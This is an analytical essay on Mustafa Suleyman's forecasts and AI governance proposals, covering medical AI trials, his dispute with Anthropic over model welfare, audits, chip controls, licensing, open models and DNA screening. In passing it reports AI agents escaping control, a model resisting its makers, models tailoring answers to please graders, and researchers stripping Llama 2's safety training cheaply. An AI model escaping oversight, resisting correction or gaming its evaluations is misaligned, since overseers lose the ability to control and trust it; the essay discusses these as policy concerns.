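Some of the best evidence comes from mammography. In a Swedish trial (Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. The AI marked suspicious areas and rated each scan's risk, so that usually only one radiologist had to read it. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent without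 significantly increasing false alarms.

Finding more cancers is useful only if it spares women harm, because some tumours would never have caused any. The team's follow-up in *The Lancet* (2026) counted the cancers found between screening rounds, which are often the dangerous ones. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. That is still a good result for a system that nearly halved radiologists' reading workload, but they continued to read every scan.

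A chatbot that patients consult alone is closer to what Suleyman described, but the evidence for it is less favourable. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to work through written medical scenarios using either one of three chatbots or their usual methods. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than people without them. Participants often gave the chatbot too little information or did not take up a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the gap arose in the conversation between person and chatbot, which a test of medical knowledge does not measure.

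Suleyman's forecast about price is plausible if it covers only the diagnosis itself. "Zero marginal cost" means that computing one more diagnosis costs the provider almost nothing. The mammogram, blood test, biopsy and treatment still cost money. His forecast runs until about 2033, so it is still open.

### Humanist superintelligence

In his later statements, Suleyman still wants people to control AI, as he told Zakaria, but he sounds much less confident. In November 2025 he set up a team at Microsoft to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, which he defines as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". In his launch essay for Microsoft AI, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he favours systems that tend to specialise in one domain over an unlimited, highly autonomous entity.

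Specialisation is the most useful part of this idea. A system that reads scans does not need to send emails or move money, and its developers can test it against a fairly complete list of what it is supposed to do. The rest of the idea describes the result Microsoft wants but not how to achieve it.

There were also commercial motives from the start. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the team as an attempt to catch up in an expensive and crowded race. When Fortune (2025) asked Suleyman about David Sacks, the White House adviser who wanted faster development and less regulation, he said Sacks was "totally right, we should accelerate".

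A month later he told Bloomberg (2025) that a superintelligence could outperform all humans combined at every task, and that it was "very uncertain how we would contain and align" one. On CNN he had cited the trend towards bigger models as reassurance about control, but if that trend were reliable, he should worry least about the biggest models.

### Companions and model welfare

His view of how an AI should present itself has changed more. In an August 2025 essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Suleyman urged developers to build AI "for people; not to be a digital person". He wrote that AI should avoid showing signs of consciousness and never play on people's empathy by claiming to suffer or to want independence.

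He had told Zakaria that Pi would give millions of people "a friend, a companion" in their pocket. The two positions are compatible if Pi never claimed to have feelings. But when a program is designed to make people feel heard, they are more likely to imagine that someone is listening. Suleyman considered this a benefit when he was selling Pi, but has since come to see it as a danger.

In September 2026, in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman applied the argument to Anthropic, which trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution. Anthropic writes in the constitution that it is uncertain whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally. Suleyman objected that the company first teaches Claude to express uncertainty about its own status and then risks treating Claude's words as evidence. He also complained that training on human traits leads Claude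 to act "like a colleague or friend", which is close to what he had once praised in Pi. He argued that consciousness very probably depends on living bodies, which have to keep themselves alive and stable.

His first objection is strong, because what a model says about its inner life is poor evidence when its developer has trained it what to say. But the same applies to a model trained to deny having an inner life, so Suleyman's preferred design would not produce better evidence. Anthropic's stated case also draws on a report, cited in its *Exploring model welfare*, by experts including the philosopher David Chalmers. They considered conscious AI a near-term possibility and argued that such systems might deserve moral consideration. Anthropic presents its work as research under uncertainty and has not claimed that Claude is conscious.

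Suleyman's biological argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He acknowledges that the science is unsettled, yet he states flatly that "AIs are not conscious". Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*, reported that Suleyman told a Fortune conference in December that the test was whether a thing can suffer, and that only something with a biological pain network can. That requirement assumes the conclusion, and anyone who thinks a machine might suffer by other means will reject it.

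Suleyman's practical argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious. A model that only acts as if its makers had wronged it could resist them just as effectively, and he thinks controlling such a system "may well be impossible". *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise reads the constitution as encouraging Claude to see itself as a free agent. But the constitution also gives its highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including a decision to shut Claude down. Experiments could test whether talk of welfare weakens that priority, but Suleyman cites none that do. The 1,200 agents in his main example did not need to believe in AI rights to escape, as he implicitly concedes when he asks readers to imagine that they had believed in them.

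Suleyman has a commercial interest in the dispute. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and pays for its models, a cost Suleyman said in June he wanted to "eliminate".

### "We should not build it"

On 30 November 2026 Suleyman told Axios about AI, "If we can't align it, we should not build it," adding that in that case "we should stop entirely" (quoted in International Business Times, *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and argues for slowing down enough to get through the period safely.

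Suleyman had made a similar pledge for Microsoft in December 2025, saying in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) that it would not continue with any system that might "run away from us". The Axios statement extends the principle to everyone. It is hard to reconcile with his 2023 defence of Inflection's own large models, that others would build them anyway, because a company that had failed to align its next model could make the same argument.

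The rule also needs a test for when a model counts as aligned. Good behaviour in ordinary evaluations is not enough, because a model whose only goal is to please its grader can pass them. Herrera (2026) reported in *'Now's the time' for top labs to coordinate on safety* that Suleyman called in September for laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to third parties. That would help outsiders judge how much harm a model could do, but they would still need a way to find out its goals.

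## What Suleyman asked governments and companies to do, and what became of it

On CNN, Suleyman did not say who should set an AI system's rules or who should check that it follows them. In 2023, the company that built the system usually did both. Inflection wrote Pi's rules, and Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that none of the known tricks for making a chatbot break its rules worked on Pi. He said anyone who found one that did should send it to him on Twitter.

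### The ten steps

The book's last chapter gives a more serious answer:

1. **Technical safety:** a research programme on the scale of Apollo, and a legal minimum for the share of company research budgets that goes to safety.
2. **Audits:** outsiders get access to AI systems and attack them on purpose to find faults.
3. **Choke points:** governments use scarce inputs, such as advanced chips, to slow development.
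4. **Makers:** critics of the technology help to build it.
5. **Businesses:** companies adopt legal structures that serve purposes besides profit.
6. **Government:** states hire experts, build technology themselves, license developers and tax automation.
7. **Alliances:** countries agree on common limits by treaty.
8. **Culture:** developers admit failures and share what they learn.
9. **Movements:** the public puts pressure on everyone else.
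10. **Coherence:** the other nine steps reinforce one another.

Suleyman pictures the steps as concentric circles, with a few engineers at the centre and the whole public at the edge. He doesn't expect any of them to work alone. Chip controls would give safety researchers more time, audits would show whether their research had worked, and treaties would stop developers from moving somewhere without rules. In an interview with Heuer (2024) in *AI and society*, he compared this with climate change, which he said companies and governments took seriously only after ordinary people did.

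Layered safeguards like these can be very effective if they fail independently. If three such safeguards each stop 80 per cent of dangerous attempts, only 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, get past all three. But if all three depend on one government, they may all fail at once if it loses interest.

Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in their box* found the steps "generally sensible". Mitcham and Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology, considered the proposals the most problematic part of the book and called many of them "deeply naive and unrealistic". They point out that Suleyman keeps writing about what "we" must do, admits that no such "we" exists, and then proposes to build one. That is a fair criticism of the treaties and the mass movement, but it matters less for measures that a single government or company could carry out.

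They also dislike the comparison with Apollo. Landing on the moon was hard, but everybody could see when the astronauts had done it. They argue that making AI safe is more like ending poverty, because people disagree about what would count as success. Researchers can still make progress on narrower problems, such as finding out whether a model's answers are merely tailored to score well with its grader, so more money would probably help. By late 2026 no government had paid for AI safety research on anything like Apollo's scale, and AI companies were doing much of that research.

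### Three rules for every laboratory

Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. When 80,000 Hours asked Suleyman what should become law for all major laboratories, he named three things.

Suleyman's first request was for "scale audits", which would establish how large each company's latest model was. Size is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do. He said in the interview that developers could now get the abilities of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from a model with about 2 billion. He added that the total computation needed for training had fallen much less, which makes computation the better measure. The European Union has since adopted a version of this idea in its AI Act, which requires a company to notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

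His second rule was that no model should make it easier for non-specialists to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He thought such capabilities were "pretty easy to document", but they have proved hard to measure. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, had wide margins of error. American developers still largely set their own thresholds.

The third was to keep AI out of elections altogether. He said a chatbot should not even explain the difference between two candidates, and that keeping AI out was worth the loss of some useful information. He accepted that people would use downloadable models for campaigning anyway, and hoped mainly to make this harder and "a little bit more taboo". Many American states have since passed much narrower laws against deceptive AI-made campaign material.

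### Who does the checking

Suleyman had already tried to set up outside oversight and failed. He told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google, and later tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. In 2019 Google appointed an outside council of nine people. It had no power to block anything and saw only what the company chose to show it. Campaigners objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her remarks about gay and transgender people. Several members left, and the council collapsed within about a week. Suleyman said the episode also made Google's parent company hesitant about DeepMind's new structure.

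He blamed the campaigners, but the arrangement was also weak, because the company could drop its overseers as soon as they caused trouble. *The Coming Wave* proposes a stronger arrangement, an international AI Audit Authority.

Suleyman was also unsure who should do the auditing. He worried about using academics, because a doctoral student who had seen inside one laboratory might soon take a job at another. He preferred the security consultants whom companies already pay to break into their computer systems, because they have a commercial reason to keep secrets and can still state publicly whether a client meets a standard. However, because their clients pay them, these consultants also have a motive to keep those clients happy.

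By late 2026 two of the leading laboratories had given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

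These evaluators have far better access than Google's council did, and they can publish unfavorable findings. But their access depends on the agreement of the companies they examine, so the answer to Suleyman's question about who verifies is still partly unsatisfactory.

### Chips

The main choke point the book identifies is the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines that TSMC depends on. Suleyman suggested in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that the thinking behind American export controls on China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

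At an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Power Paradox*, Suleyman called the chip controls "a declaration of economic war" on China and told Americans to expect retaliation. He thought the first controls had done little because Nvidia was selling China a slightly weakened chip, but he expected the next ones to stop Chinese companies from training models several generations beyond GPT-4. He also thought the chips could serve as leverage to bring China into talks on safety.

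At the same event, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, raised the main difficulty, which is that a choke point of this kind becomes weaker the more a government uses it. She argued that denying China the machines to make chips would keep it dependent on American suppliers, but that denying it finished chips as well gave China, and companies everywhere else, a strong reason to build supply chains without the United States.

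Chinese laboratories were only some months behind the best American models in late 2026, so the controls have not shut them out as Suleyman expected. One reason is that they could rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to chips abroad entirely. So chip controls can probably still delay Chinese laboratories, but they have done much less to produce the joint safety rules that Suleyman hoped to get in return.

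### Licensing

Suleyman wanted governments to license the developers of powerful AI, using aviation as a model. He told Axios that aircraft were "unbelievably safe" because of an extremely strict licensing regime. AI was not yet doing real harm, he said, but he would rather act too early and slow some innovation than wait. He expected companies to welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than those of 2023. He predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that this would take twelve to eighteen months.

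The comparison with aircraft has a technical problem. Suleyman told the Council that some aircraft components have a failure rate of one in ten million. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need *n* trials without a single failure, where

(1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 30 million

Aviation engineers test a system and also calculate its reliability from the known properties of its parts and from its backups. Toner pointed out that the techniques used to assure an autopilot do not work on deep neural networks. A licensing body could still demand good security, honest reporting and a long list of tests, but it couldn't yet certify a model the way aviation regulators certify a wing.

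Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body in September 2023, according to CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, but Congress has not created one. With no such body in place, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, which in effect forced the models off the market. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had vetted, yet a White House official insisted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that companies did not need permission to release a model.

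This has some of the force of licensing but lacks its main advantages, published criteria and a right of appeal. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and wants an American-led body to test frontier models. Amodei has called for a regulator modelled on the US aviation authority, much as Suleyman did three years earlier.

The proposals in Washington differ widely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which has not become law. The Next Web reported in October that a draft Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A licence would work in almost the opposite way, because the developer would have to make the case for safety first.

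Licensing also tends to favour large companies. If compliance costs $10 million, it adds 1 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but doubles the cost of a $10 million one. Regulators could exempt small developers by licensing only the largest runs, but as methods improve, smaller runs will produce dangerous models too. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold, and start-ups would face the compliance costs as well. Suleyman acknowledged that companies might bend regulation to their own advantage, but he mostly responded by telling governments to guard against it.

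### Models that anyone can download

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he was glad Meta had released Llama 2, but he objected to continuing to release every new generation. He had in mind models trained with a hundred to ten thousand times as much computation. *The Coming Wave* goes further in a passage quoted by P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*. The book accepts that preventing the spread of such models means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", and concludes that complete openness would push humanity off the narrow path.

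Suleyman and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, disagreed about how much protection a developer can build into a model before releasing it. Wiblin first called it trivial to remove safety training from a downloaded model. Suleyman thought it was "pretty hard" and required significant expertise. Within two months, researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported removing the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Suleyman's other suggestion, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, is more promising because an attacker then has to add that knowledge to the model.

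Someone had told Suleyman that restricting open models was like trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands. He called this "absolutely spot on" and said people needed to discuss the issue anyway. Companies in China, France and the United States were still publishing large models in late 2026.

### The plan in Foreign Affairs

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* article, Suleyman and Ian Bremmer proposed five principles for governing AI worldwide. Governance should be precautionary, with developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe. It should be agile enough to change with the technology, and inclusive, so that technology companies attend summits and sign agreements alongside states. It should also be impermeable, with no country or part of the supply chain left out, and targeted, with different tools for different risks.

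On this basis the article proposed three institutions:

| Proposed institution | Model | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific body to assess AI and its risks | The UN's climate panel | The UN has set one up |
| An arrangement between the United States and China to prevent an arms race, with checks on chips and data centres | Arms control | Nothing comparable exists |
| A Geotechnology Stability Board to respond to crises and take down dangerous open models | The Financial Stability Board | Nothing comparable exists |

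In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy. It is the easiest of the three to create because no government has to give anything up.

The second is much harder because, as the article explains, Washington and Beijing each fear falling behind more than they fear the technology. Suleyman and Bremmer replied that both governments would still want to keep dangerous systems away from criminals and terrorists, and that inspectors could monitor chips and data centres. The two countries have reached at least one small agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though they set up no way to check compliance.

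Impermeability is the most questionable principle. The article argues that governance "can have no gaps" because a single rogue system could do enormous damage. If that is right, any plan that governments might realistically agree on will fail. Suleyman was more sensible when he told 80,000 Hours that nobody could eliminate the risk from bad actors and that the aim was to make misuse as hard as possible. Most of his ten steps have no hope of closing every gap, but they are worth trying if the aim is to make misuse harder.

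The article also called for a new regulatory framework "from the ground up". But at the Council on Foreign Relations, Suleyman said existing regimes could achieve a lot, and he strongly agreed with Toner that aviation and medical regulators should handle AI in their own fields. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy complained from the audience that the article ignored almost a decade of work on AI at the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Bremmer answered that the institutions had existed but national leaders had only just begun to care.

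### Screening DNA orders

Synthetic biology has a choke point as well, because almost anyone who wants to engineer a pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA or RNA. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* says controls have the most leverage at this point in the chain. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is.

In June 2026, Suleyman signed an open letter asking Congress to make this screening compulsory, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which published the text, concedes that the evidence on how much AI now contributes to biological risk is "genuinely mixed", but argues that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI.

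NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines will have to block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

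This improves on the previous system, in which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves (CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the change). But it doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, the buyers who matter most if the attacker is a lone amateur, as Suleyman feared.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing the journal *Science*, describes other gaps that biosecurity researchers found. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker might get round the minimum length by splitting up orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Records let investigators trace split orders afterwards, but that may be too late to prevent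 an attack.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, but neither is law. An American law might have effects well beyond the United States, because foreign suppliers would want to keep selling there. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks market access could spread screening around the world without a treaty. Of all the measures Suleyman has supported, screening seems the most likely to work, because the industry is fairly small and many of its biggest companies already screen.

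### Building what he warned about

Suleyman's fourth step asks critics of AI to become makers, because he thinks credible critics need practical experience. Becoming makers also gives them a financial interest in what they criticise, as he had. In September 2023 Inflection had 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running and expected to have 22,000 by December. He told 80,000 Hours that within eighteen months Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the best then available. This expansion was the background to Wiblin's question about speeding up the race.

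Suleyman defended building such models by saying that others would do so anyway. He also said Inflection was "not an AGI company" and was not trying to build a superintelligence. He said it was not working on autonomy or self-improving systems, the two capabilities that worried him most, and promised to step back from them when that became necessary.

Suleyman acknowledged that his support for restricting open models was "a bit of a total conflict of interest", since restrictions would protect his company, which had raised a great deal of money. He said he hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin, who had no AI company, said he agreed.

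Suleyman's conflict of interest does not make his arguments wrong, and some of his proposals would have gone against his own interests. Licensing would have applied to Inflection, and he published its chip numbers while urging Google DeepMind to disclose how much computation it used. But several of his restrictions would have fallen mainly on others, such as Chinese laboratories, developers of open models and companies building autonomous agents.

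His reply answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, because someone can build chatbots and want rules for more dangerous systems without contradiction. But it does not answer Wiblin's charge about the race, since buying thousands of chips and announcing ever larger models puts pressure on competitors whatever the buyer intends. Only Suleyman could enforce his promise to step back, because he would decide when the moment had come, and two years later he set up Microsoft's superintelligence team.
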